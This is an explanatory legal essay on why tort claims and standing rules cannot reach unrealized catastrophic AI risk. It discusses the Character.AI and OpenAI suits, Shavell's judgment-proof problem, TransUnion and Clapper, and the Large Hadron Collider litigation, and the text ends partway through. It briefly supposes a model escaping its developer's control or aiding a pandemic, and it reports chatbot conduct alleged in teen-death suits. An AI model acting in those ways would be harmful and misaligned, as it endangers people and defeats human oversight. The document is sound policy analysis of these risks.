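# Why tort law cannot reach unrealized catastrophic AI risks, and what fills the gap

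## What a tort claim requires and what an unrealized catastrophe lacks

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Each American state has its own tort law, which judges have built up case by case, and it applies by default to almost any activity that puts other people at risk. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are subject to it, as drivers and drug makers are. Unlike most defendants, these companies have acknowledged that their technology could someday destroy humanity, as Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

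In September 2026, lawyers were discussing whether anyone could sue before a catastrophe happens if AI executives say their product could end humanity. The legal news service Law360 reported their answer as "not so fast" in a headline that also asked *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* An AI catastrophe is for now an unrealized risk, which is a chance of harm that someone's conduct has created but that has not yet turned into harm. Most of tort law deals with harm that has already happened.

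### What a plaintiff must prove

Negligence is the most general tort, and a plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who are not its customers.

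Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Courts consider safety statutes, expert opinion and industry custom, but custom is not decisive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 ruling on a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Going without one was common at the time, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of one. By that reasoning, a frontier developer that skipped a cheap safety test could not defend itself by showing that its rivals skipped it too.

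To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness and that it was a foreseeable result. OpenAI disputes causation in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a pending California suit over the death of a 16-year-old. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had shown risk factors for years before he used it.

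Foreseeability is a harder test to apply. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, anticipates that developers will call a harm unforeseeable because an autonomous system caused it in a novel or obscure way. The article proposes that courts relax the test in the plaintiff's favour when deciding whether a duty exists, but still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and causation. Here the executives' warnings do help a plaintiff because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a company that acknowledges the possibility of serious misuse makes it easier for a court to find that misuse foreseeable.

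However, a warning cannot replace the injury that a negligence claim requires. A driver who runs a red light at an empty crossroads has been careless, and a police officer may fine him, but nobody can sue him for negligence because he hit nobody. A developer that trains a dangerous model is in the same position if no harm results.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and apply versions of it to defective products. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI development could conceivably count as abnormally dangerous, since only a few firms do it and the possible harms are unusually large. They add that courts hesitate to expand the list of such activities. Even if courts did include AI development, the plaintiff would still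 have to prove an injury, though not a breach.

A plaintiff who wins usually receives damages, which are money to compensate for the loss, with punitive damages added in the worst cases. A court can also grant an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. American judges have long had the power to issue one against a threatened tort, before anyone is harmed, if the harm is imminent and money could not repair it. Money could not repair human extinction, but a plaintiff would struggle to show imminence, because a judge will want evidence that the harm is close and likely as well as severe.

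### A death that tort law could reach

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* shows how these rules work after a death. In April 2023, at age 14, Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, celebrities and others. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. Later that year his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

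In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) allowed most of the suit to go on. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the ruling settled nothing about what the app had done to the boy. It did settle, for this case, several questions about how the elements apply to a chatbot:

- **Duty.** Garcia argued that the company's control over its chatbots gave it a special responsibility for her son. The court found no authority for that, since such duties arise from physical custody, as when a hospital confines a patient. It found a duty on a broader ground. Under Florida law, anyone whose conduct creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take precautions against it, and the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it.
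- **Product.** The app counted as a product so far as the claims concerned its design, for example the lack of age checks. The ideas that its characters expressed did not.
- **Causation.** On the claim that the company failed to warn of the dangers, it was enough at this stage for Garcia to allege that she would have kept her son off the app had she known of them.

The case never reached a jury. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several such suits on undisclosed terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The judge dismissed the case the same month, as Mealey's reported in *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026). Tort claims usually end in settlement, which is one reason the law on AI develops slowly, because a settlement leaves no judgment for later courts to follow. The Raine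 case may still produce a judgment. It is one of the suits against OpenAI proceeding together in San Francisco, where the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney for its assets, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A family with an unpaid claim against the company would have to compete with its other creditors for whatever those assets fetch. A plaintiff needs a defendant who is both liable and able to pay, so it can matter a lot that the Florida court kept Google in the case, on allegations that Google had supplied a component of the product and knowingly assisted Character.AI.

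### Four obstacles

Now suppose that nobody has died, but the plaintiff fears that a model might one day help someone start a pandemic or might escape its developer's control. Such a plaintiff faces four obstacles: there is no injury yet, the plaintiff may lack standing, the worst outcomes would leave no survivors to bring a claim and no court to hear it, and no defendant could pay for the damage from those outcomes.

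Injury and standing are separate requirements, though people often confuse them because a plaintiff may lack both when a catastrophe has not happened. Injury is an element of negligence, so without it the claim fails in both state and federal court. Standing limits a court's power to hear a case, and requires the plaintiff to have a sufficient stake in the dispute. Federal courts derive their standing rules from Article III of the Constitution and require an "injury in fact", which can include imminent harm. Article III does not bind state courts, and some of them have less strict standing rules.

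A plaintiff can therefore have standing without having a complete tort claim. Someone in real and immediate danger might have standing in federal court to ask for an injunction, yet have no claim to damages for negligence. In a state court with looser standing rules, a plaintiff who fears a more distant harm might get a hearing and then lose because the tort is incomplete. The two requirements also differ in who can change them. A legislature can create a new claim that doesn't require injury, but Congress cannot waive the injury that Article III requires for standing in federal court. A state legislature can, however, loosen the standing rules of its own courts.

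If a catastrophe occurs, the injury will be beyond dispute, but there may be no one left to sue. The seriousness of this obstacle depends on the scale of the disaster. Extinction would make a lawsuit impossible, but a disaster that killed a million people would leave many plaintiffs and, most likely, working courts. Those plaintiffs would face more familiar difficulties. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that victims may never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone which one, and that judges sometimes hold back from imposing liability that they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate".

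The lack of a solvent defendant becomes a problem much earlier. A company can lose no more than it has, and lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Character.AI's collapse is a small example of how little a company may leave behind. Kierans and colleagues compare frontier AI with nuclear power, where a bad enough accident could cause more harm than the whole industry could pay for.

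Without an injury or standing, no one can sue today. A catastrophe would also prevent a suit if it left no survivors to bring one or no money to pay damages. Because of that prospect, a firm that will never have to pay the full damages already has less reason to be careful.

### Shavell on liability and regulation

The economist Steven Shavell worked out that effect in the 1980s, with ordinary industrial accidents and pollution in mind. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares making people pay for the harm they do with telling them beforehand what precautions to take. Liability has the advantage if firms know more about their own risks than a regulator does, because a poorly informed regulator will demand precautions that are too strict or too lax, whereas a firm that expects to pay for the harm can choose its own. Liability also costs less to run, since courts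 act only when harm occurs. Regulation has the advantage if the injurer could not pay for the whole harm, or might escape suit because the victims are scattered, the harm takes years to appear or its source is hard to trace. Since most serious risks have features of both kinds, Shavell favoured using liability and regulation together.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. A firm spends *x* a year on care. The yearly probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident would do harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm under strict liability whose assets *w* are smaller than *h* can lose only *w*, so it minimizes *x + p(x)w*. It therefore spends too little on care and has too much reason to take up the dangerous activity.

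Invented figures can illustrate the gap between expected harm and expected liability. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If its developer is worth $500 billion, the developer's expected liability is only $50 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk entirely for $200 million a year would leave society $800 million a year better off but the developer $150 million a year worse off, so a developer motivated only by liability would not take it.

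The firm bears one-twentieth of the expected loss in this example, and better knowledge of the odds would not change that fraction. At a chance of 1 in 100 a year, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the firm's share $5 billion. Any chance of escaping suit lowers the share further. If victims managed to sue only half the time, the firm's expected liability would fall from $50 million to $25 million. For extinction it would be zero, however rich the firm, because no one would be left to sue.

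Shavell also showed that the choice between negligence and strict liability makes some difference here. Suppose the best available precaution costs $40 million a year and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the firm would not take it, because spending $40 million would cut its expected liability by only $25 million, from $50 million to $25 million. Under negligence, a firm that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so the firm would spend the $40 million to avoid the whole $50 million. Negligence can therefore induce care in some firms that have too few assets for strict liability to do so, though it would still not induce the firm to take the $200 million precaution.

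Firms also have reasons besides liability to be careful. Their executives would die in an extinction along with everyone else, and they would lose customers and staff in a lesser disaster. But these motives, like liability, work only on people who believe in the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that under a liability regime, the firms that push ahead hardest may be those that judge their models the safest, however irrationally. In the example above, a developer that put the yearly chance of disaster at one in a billion would calculate its expected liability at $500.

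Shavell's test gives a mixed result for frontier AI. The possible harm far exceeds any firm's assets, which favors regulation, but developers know much more about their models than regulators do, which favors liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues also count it among tort law's strengths that courts can judge each case after the fact instead of having to keep rules up to date, but they would choose regulation if they had to choose. Ramakrishnan, one of the colleagues, has since gone further. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he defends negligence as the main form of liability for AI developers but calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". A developer that investigates a danger may create evidence that a plaintiff will later use to prove carelessness, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason not to investigate. This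 weakens the best argument for relying on liability, which is that firms know their own risks. They know them only if they investigate, and the rest of society depends on them to do so.

Lawmakers and courts can deal with such a risk in four ways. Under ex post liability, a court orders payment after harm has happened. The injured have to sue, and before any harm occurs the prospect of liability can only deter. Ex ante regulation imposes duties that officials can enforce before any harm, but it needs a legislature willing to act and a regulator able to understand the technology. Compulsory insurance adds an insurer's money to the developer's own and charges the developer a yearly premium for a remote liability, provided that some insurer will write the policy. In a public nuisance suit, a state asks a judge to end an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, and it can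 seek an injunction without waiting for a private victim to sue.

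## Feared harm in federal court: TransUnion v. Ramirez

Anyone who fears an AI catastrophe and wants to sue in federal court must show standing, whether they seek damages or an injunction. The Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) is the leading recent ruling on when a harm that has not happened is enough for standing. The plaintiffs feared only that a lender might see a false entry in their credit files, which is a slight harm next to a catastrophe, but the justices stated a rule for risk in general.

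### The false alerts

TransUnion is one of the three big American credit reporting agencies. In 2002 it began selling an add-on that warned businesses if a customer might be on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, with whom Americans generally may not do business. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people who shared a name with someone on the list. TransUnion had notice of the problem. In 2005 a woman born in 1944 sued after the company matched her to a woman born in 1971. The jury found for her and added a handwritten note to its verdict urging TransUnion to overhaul its practices.

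Sergio Ramirez learned of his alert in February 2011, when he tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer ran a credit check and refused to sell to him, so his wife had to buy the car in her name. He later cancelled a trip to Mexico. Ramirez sued under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures to keep their files accurate. For a willful violation, a consumer can recover between $100 and $1,000 without proving a financial loss, plus punitive damages.

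Ramirez sued on behalf of the 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent similar letters about a possible match during about seven months of 2011. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reduced the punitive damages, bringing the total to about $40 million.

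Before the trial, the two sides agreed that during those seven months TransUnion had sent potential creditors credit reports with the alert for only 1,853 class members, including Ramirez. For the other 6,332, it had kept the alert in its own files, and this difference later decided the case.

### Why the 6,332 lost

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the 1,853 had standing to recover for the inaccurate files and the 6,332 did not. On two lesser claims, about the format of the company's letters, only Ramirez had standing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that an injury must be "concrete", and that judges should ask whether it is closely related to a harm for which American courts have traditionally allowed suits. Telling a car dealer that a customer is a potential terrorist is close to defamation, but storing the same falsehood in a database is not. Kavanaugh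 compared the stored files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

The 6,332 class members also argued that they had faced a risk, because TransUnion could have sent out their reports at any moment. Kavanaugh's reply is the part of the opinion that matters most for AI. He wrote that plaintiffs need standing for each form of relief they want. Someone who faces a future harm can ask for an injunction to prevent it, provided that the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". In a suit for damages, the risk on its own is not enough. The victim can sue if the harm occurs, but if it never does, there is nothing to compensate. Kavanaugh gave the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. She cannot sue him for damages, although she could if he had hit her.

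The majority also thought the risk too speculative, since the 6,332 had not shown that businesses were likely to request their reports or that TransUnion would otherwise release them. It took no position on whether present emotional harm from knowing about a risk could support standing. The 6,332 could not rely on such harm because they had not shown that they even knew of the alerts. That obstacle would not apply to people who fear AI, since they know of the risk.

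To show why Congress cannot waive this requirement, Kavanaugh imagined a law that gave every American a right to clean air and $100 from any business that violated any pollution law anywhere. A Hawaii resident could not use that law to sue in federal court over a factory's pollution of land in Maine. By the same reasoning, Congress could create a right not to be put at risk by a frontier developer, but federal courts could not award damages to people who had suffered only the risk.

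Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the main dissent, which the Court's three liberal justices joined. He argued that early American courts required proof of damage only when the defendant had breached a duty owed to the whole community. A plaintiff whose own rights had been violated, for example by a trespass on his land, could sue without such proof. In his view, TransUnion owed its duty of accuracy to each consumer, so each could sue. Thomas also noted that TransUnion had sent out false alerts on nearly a quarter of the class in seven months, and he asked what percentage would be enough if that was not. He cited a 2016 ruling in which the Court had told a lower court to consider the degree of risk in a suit for damages, an instruction that would have been pointless if risk could never support damages. In a separate dissent, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that it was not speculative to expect a company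 that sells credit reports to sell one.

The dissenters had the better argument on the likelihood of harm. But Thomas's theory would help a person who fears extinction only if some law gave each individual a right against being put at risk. Negligence law gives no such right, so Congress would have to create one. Even then, the majority's holding means that a violation of that right would not by itself give the person standing to sue in federal court.

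### How close the harm must be

That leaves the injunction, which requires an imminent and substantial risk. The Supreme Court set out the basic three-part test for standing in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A plaintiff must show an injury in fact that is concrete, particularized, and actual or imminent. The injury must be traceable to the defendant's conduct rather than to the independent action of someone not before the court. It must also be likely, not merely speculative, that a favorable ruling would redress the injury.

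In *Lujan*, conservation groups challenged a rule that freed federal agencies from consulting wildlife officials about projects they funded abroad. Two members feared for animals they hoped to see: crocodiles in Egypt, and elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka. Each had visited before and intended to return, but neither had definite plans. Asked when she would return to Sri Lanka, one mentioned the civil war there and answered, "Not next year, I will say." The Supreme Court held that such "some day" intentions did not make an injury imminent. Justice Antonin Scalia conceded that imminence is "a somewhat elastic concept", but he would not stretch it to cover an injury that lay at an indefinite future time and depended partly on the plaintiffs' own choices.

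The Court was stricter in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers had challenged a 2008 law that made it easier for the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They feared that it would pick up their own conversations with clients and sources. Five justices ruled that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that this one was not, because it would happen only if five things did:

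1. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
2. It would have to use the 2008 law and not one of its other powers.
3. The special court that oversees such surveillance would have to approve.
4. The interception would have to succeed.
5. The plaintiffs would have to be parties to the conversations that the government intercepted.

Some of the plaintiffs had spent money on precautions, such as travelling to meet people in person. The majority refused to count these costs, because otherwise anyone could gain standing by spending money on a precaution. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the interceptions were as likely as most future events that common sense predicts. One plaintiff was a lawyer whose client had already had thousands of calls and emails intercepted by the government.

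In a footnote, however, the *Clapper* majority acknowledged that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead of literal certainty. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), Justice Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that a future injury could support standing if it was "certainly impending" or if there was a "substantial risk" of it. An anti-abortion group had accused an Ohio congressman of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion". Ohio law made it a crime to make certain false statements about candidates, and a state panel had found probable cause that the group had broken it. The group planned to say similar things in future elections and wanted a ruling that the law was unconstitutional.

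The Supreme Court let Susan B. Anthony List's suit go ahead before anyone had prosecuted the group. The state had already acted against the group once, which was good evidence that it might do so again, and any person could file a complaint. The threat of proceedings before a state commission, which could lead to prosecution, was enough. SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5* (2014) pointed out that the justices did not find a substantial risk of criminal prosecution itself. Courts may therefore require less when the threat comes from a government enforcing its own law, but that does not help someone who fears harm from an AI system.

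### Small risks and harms that everyone shares

The best authority for a plaintiff who faces a small chance of serious harm is *NRDC v. EPA*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 2006. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged exemptions from a ban on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. For any one person, the exemptions added a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000. The judges first ruled that the group lacked standing, but they reversed themselves on rehearing because they inferred that two to four of its nearly half a million members would get cancer from the exemptions. The group still lost on other grounds, and the judges left open whether this kind of calculation was the right approach.

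Three years later, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*. One of the groups had more than 700,000 members and argued that some of them were bound to visit the forests at issue. The majority required a group to identify particular members who would suffer harm, except where the conduct affects every member. Extinction would plainly affect every member, so *Summers* weakens a claim about extinction less than one about cancer.

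*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the best precedent on harms that everyone shares. Massachusetts sued the Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Five justices found that rising seas had already begun to submerge the state's coast. They held that the state could sue even though climate change would hurt many others too and regulating American cars would only slow the warming. The majority wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real". No other sentence in the Court's standing cases helps a plaintiff who fears an AI catastrophe as much, but Massachusetts had three advantages that an ordinary resident lacks. The majority gave it "special solicitude" because it was a state, Congress had expressly provided for suits against the agency, and some of the injury had already happened.

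In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court allowed a group of voters to sue for information about an organization's political spending, although every other voter had the same interest in it. The majority explained that a widely shared harm can still be concrete, and gave a mass tort as an example. In *TransUnion*, the Court described *Akins* as a case about laws that entitle the public to information, which limits its use elsewhere. But the point about mass torts does not depend on *Akins* alone, because in *Lujan* the Court also distinguished a concrete injury to many people from the complaint of a citizen who merely wants the government to obey the law.

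### A resident against a frontier developer

Suppose a Denver resident sues a frontier developer in federal court because she believes its next model could lead to human extinction. A claim for damages would fail at once under *TransUnion* because, like the woman in the Court's example who got home safely ahead of a reckless driver, she has not suffered the harm she was at risk of. She would have to ask for an injunction instead.

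Her claim is strongest on the nature of the injury. Extinction would kill her, and physical harm is the most obvious kind of concrete injury. It would also affect her "in a personal and individual way", which is how the Supreme Court defined a particularized injury in *Lujan*. Because it would kill everyone else too, it would be a mass tort, and a judge who dismissed the case merely because everyone is in the same danger would be misreading the precedents.

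The claim fails because the injury is not imminent. To find it imminent, a court would have to assume that the developer will build a model capable of causing extinction, that the model will try to do so or fall into the hands of someone who will, that the developer's safeguards will fail, and that governments and other companies will not stop the disaster in time. This looks much like the chain of possibilities in *Clapper*. Even if each step were as likely as not, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent, a horrifying risk of extinction but far from "certainly impending".

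The resident has some evidence that the *Clapper* plaintiffs lacked, because she can quote the developer's own executives, while they could only guess at what the government was doing. The executives' warnings might be enough at the start of a case, when general allegations of injury can suffice. Before trial, though, the developer could demand specific facts, and a statement that AI could one day end humanity contains neither a date nor a probability. Nobody can yet trace the path to extinction in the way that alfalfa farmers traced the risk to their crops in 2010, when the Court found that they had standing to sue over possible contamination from genetically engineered crops. The farmers could show where the engineered seed was growing and that bees carry pollen at least two to ten miles.

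The "substantial risk" test suits her better because judges have never fixed a minimum probability. Few people would board a plane that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing, and a risk of that size to all of humanity is substantial in the ordinary sense. But in the cases that accepted a substantial risk, the justices asked how likely the harm was and did not say that its severity could make up for a low probability. The sentence about remote catastrophe in *Massachusetts v. EPA* supports weighing severity this way, but the state could also point to coastline it had already lost. In *Duke Power* (1978), the Court had avoided the question for nuclear accidents by relying on a power plant's ordinary effects on its neighbors.

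*NRDC v. EPA* helps the resident less than it seems to. If extinction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year, the resident's own risk is twenty times the lifetime cancer risk that the judges accepted in 2006. But adding up members' risks makes an injury to at least one of them likely only when the risks fall on people separately. Among half a million people who each have a 1 in 200,000 chance of cancer, the odds are better than 90 percent that at least one will get it. Extinction would kill all of them or none, so although the group could expect an average of 50 deaths a year, there would still be a 99.99 percent chance that no member died that way this year. A large membership therefore cannot turn a small risk of extinction into a near-certain injury to someone. A court would have to accept a low probability as sufficient in itself, which the *NRDC* court did not have to do. The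 resident would also have only the opinions of experts who disagree with one another, whereas the cancer estimate came from an atmospheric scientist who could calculate the effect of a known quantity of a known chemical.

Traceability depends on the scenario. If the model escaped the developer's control, the link to the developer would be direct. If a terrorist used the model to make a weapon, the developer would blame the terrorist's independent choice, and the resident would have to show that the developer had made the attack possible. She would also have to explain why this developer, rather than a rival, is likely to be the source of the disaster.

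Redress is nearly as hard to show as imminence. An order against one developer would leave the others free to carry on, including foreign companies that an American court may be unable to reach. In *Lujan*, the United States was paying less than 10 percent of the cost of the project in Sri Lanka, and four justices saw no reason to think that the animals would be any safer if the funding stopped. *Massachusetts v. EPA* points the other way, since the majority accepted a partial reduction in the risk as enough. Which precedent fits better depends on how the rivals would respond. The resident would benefit a little, as Massachusetts did, if one company's pause slowed the whole field, but she might end up in more danger if customers and researchers moved to a less careful competitor. Suing all the American developers together would strengthen her case, but it would not answer the objection that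 foreign ones could carry on.

The *Clapper* majority also repeated an older rule that the lack of any other possible plaintiff is not a reason to find standing. So it rejected the kind of argument she could make about a disaster with no survivors, that courts must act beforehand because nobody could sue afterwards.

Congress could make it easier for the resident to sue by giving her a procedure to enforce. The Supreme Court explained in *Lujan* that someone living next to the site of a planned dam can sue if the licensing agency fails to prepare an environmental impact statement, even if the neighbor can't prove that the statement would stop the dam and construction will take many years. Someone across the country can't sue, because the dam doesn't threaten them. If a statute required a federal agency to assess catastrophic risks before licensing a model, the resident could argue that she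 is in the neighbor's position because extinction threatens everyone, wherever they live. She would be suing the agency and could win at most an assessment. She would still have to persuade a judge that the danger to her was real, but she would have less to prove about when it would arrive or whether the assessment would avert it.

### What state courts may hear

None of these rules binds a state court. In a footnote to his *TransUnion* dissent, Thomas suggested that the company might have won a "pyrrhic victory", because Congress could still create rights for consumers, and state courts could hear the suits to enforce them that federal courts no longer could. A defendant could not move such a suit to federal court, where defendants often prefer to be, because the federal court would lack the power to decide it.

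Thomas relied on *ASARCO Inc. v. Kadish* (1989), in which taxpayers and a teachers' association challenged how Arizona leased mineral rights on state land. Their interest was too slight for standing in federal court, but Arizona's courts heard the case and the state's supreme court ruled in their favor. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this because state courts may apply their own standing rules even when they decide questions of federal law. Negligence and public nuisance are state-law claims, so a resident who fears extinction gives up little by starting in a state court. Some states have adopted the federal test, though, and a resident there would face the same difficulties as in federal court.

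*ASARCO* also protects defendants. The Supreme Court heard an appeal from the mining companies that held the leases, even though the original plaintiffs could never have sued in federal court. The state court's judgment had put the companies' leases in doubt, which was an injury in fact. If a state court ordered a frontier developer to stop training a model, the developer would have an equally concrete injury. It could ask the Supreme Court to review the decision if it had raised a federal defense, such as that the order violated its freedom of speech.

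## A suit to prevent the end of the world: Sancho v. Department of Energy

In 2008, two plaintiffs asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which they thought might destroy the Earth. The collider is a 27-kilometer ring of magnets under the French-Swiss border near Geneva, in which physicists smash protons together at almost the speed of light. CERN, an intergovernmental laboratory, built and runs it.

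The plaintiffs were Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*. They had no lawyer. Their complaint described three ways a collision might end the world. It might create a microscopic black hole that swallowed the planet, or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might start another runaway reaction by creating a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole.

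### The case in Hawaii

Wagner and Sancho based their suit mainly on the National Environmental Policy Act and brought no tort claim. The Act requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before it takes a "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. The United States had helped pay for the collider, so they argued that its agencies owed the public such a statement. If they had won, they would have gotten a study and perhaps a pause while the agencies wrote it. They also invoked two European policy documents, one on the precautionary principle, but Judge Helen Gillmor rejected that claim at the hearing because neither document was part of American law.

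In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Gillmor dismissed the rest of the suit because the American role was too small to be a major federal action. The government had contributed $531 million, less than 10 percent of the construction cost, and had agreed to help build 38 of the roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets. It could attend CERN council meetings but not vote. Gillmor wrote that the scientific debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that Congress had not passed the environmental law to bring that debate into court. She did not rule on the government's argument that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

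In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges decided the case on standing, holding that Wagner failed every part of the test. He had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury in fact. The United States did not control CERN, so its failure to write an impact statement would not cause the Earth's destruction. Because nobody had properly served CERN, it was not a party, and a ruling for Wagner would have changed nothing at the collider. A group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates, had urged much the same result in a brief from the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009).

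Wagner was suing to enforce a procedure, like the neighbor of the planned dam in *Lujan*, but the judges held that even such a plaintiff must show a credible threat of harm. Their order is weak authority because it is three pages long and not binding precedent, and the judges did not explain why the threat lacked credibility or how likely a disaster would have to be. Their points about control and redress also depended on CERN being a foreign body outside the case. An American frontier developer controls its own training runs, and a plaintiff can easily serve it with a lawsuit.

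### What the German court required

Other opponents of the collider sued in Europe. A Swiss court dismissed one suit because a treaty gave CERN immunity. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometers from the laboratory, got a fuller answer by suing her own government. Germany has a vote on CERN's council, and she wanted the courts to make the government press for a limit on the collider's energy until experiments had disproved the danger. The limit would be set at a level that older machines had already reached. She relied on the right to life in the German constitution, which obliges the state to protect people from others as well as to refrain from killing them.

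In February 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the BVerfG (2010), refused to take up her complaint, though its reasoning began in her favor. The judges wrote that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project might cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, that harm must be practically ruled out under the current state of science and technology. The German court thus accepted that the severity of a harm can make up for its low probability, a question American judges have left open.

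The complaint failed because she had not shown that there was any danger to weigh. The court set out what a credible warning needs:

- **An answer to the other side.** A general distrust of physics is not enough, and neither is an isolated warning. The complainant must deal with the arguments that scientists have made against her.
- **An adequate scientific level.** Her argument cannot depend on assumptions that contradict the established knowledge of the field. She had relied partly on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or worked out.
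- **A path to disaster that others can check.** Otherwise anyone could block any experiment by inventing a warning to fit it.

She could not avoid these requirements by telling the government to prove her wrong or by pointing to the size of the disaster she feared. An English-language news report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), quoted the court as finding her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". The judges also held that weighing rival scientific opinions was the government's job, and that courts should check only whether it had done so responsibly.

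### Assessing the assessors

No court in either country decided for itself whether the collider was safe. The law professor Eric Johnson thought a court should be able to. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he first asked whether judges can forbid something merely because it is dangerous. They rarely do, since police and regulators usually deal with such dangers, but he found an exception from 1946. A railroad wanted to stop a Kentucky coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the mountainside might slide onto a train. The trial judge refused to forbid the removal, reasoning that a fatal slide would take an unlikely coincidence. A federal appeals court reversed him, writing that "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

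That sentence is about as helpful as any that an opponent of AI development could quote, and it comes from a private dispute that involved no environmental statute. But the facts were more ordinary. The trial judge had found that the ground would possibly, even probably, slip. Any judge can understand a landslide, but few could follow the physics of black holes, and Johnson showed that the usual ways around that problem fail too. A court can ask whether an expert's theory is testable, but a test could confirm the plaintiffs' theory only by destroying the world. It can ask whether most physicists accept the theory, but the plaintiffs' complaint was that physicists had misjudged the risk of their own experiment.

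Cost-benefit analysis does not help much either. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had estimated that an earlier collider on Long Island would bring a net loss of $100 million, assuming a 1 in 10 million chance of human extinction each year. Johnson raised the assumed yearly benefit of the research from $250 million to $350 million and lowered the assumed value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. With those changes, the same calculation gave a net gain of $1.1 billion.

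At the time, many federal courts would grant a temporary injunction if the plaintiff raised "serious questions" and the balance of hardships tipped sharply in the plaintiff's favor. The Supreme Court had by then made such injunctions harder to get. In *Winter v. NRDC*, a 2008 case about naval sonar and whales, it required proof that irreparable harm was likely, not just possible. The end of the world outweighs any delay to physics, so for Johnson the case depended on whether the questions were serious. He proposed that a judge decide this by examining the people who vouched for the collider's safety and how they had reached their conclusions, and he suggested four lines of inquiry.

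The judge would begin by asking how well the underlying theory had held up. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, on certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider could. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate at once, but in 2004 a pioneer of evaporation theory questioned it. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a new and highly complex argument, based partly on observations of eight white dwarfs (small, very dense stars).

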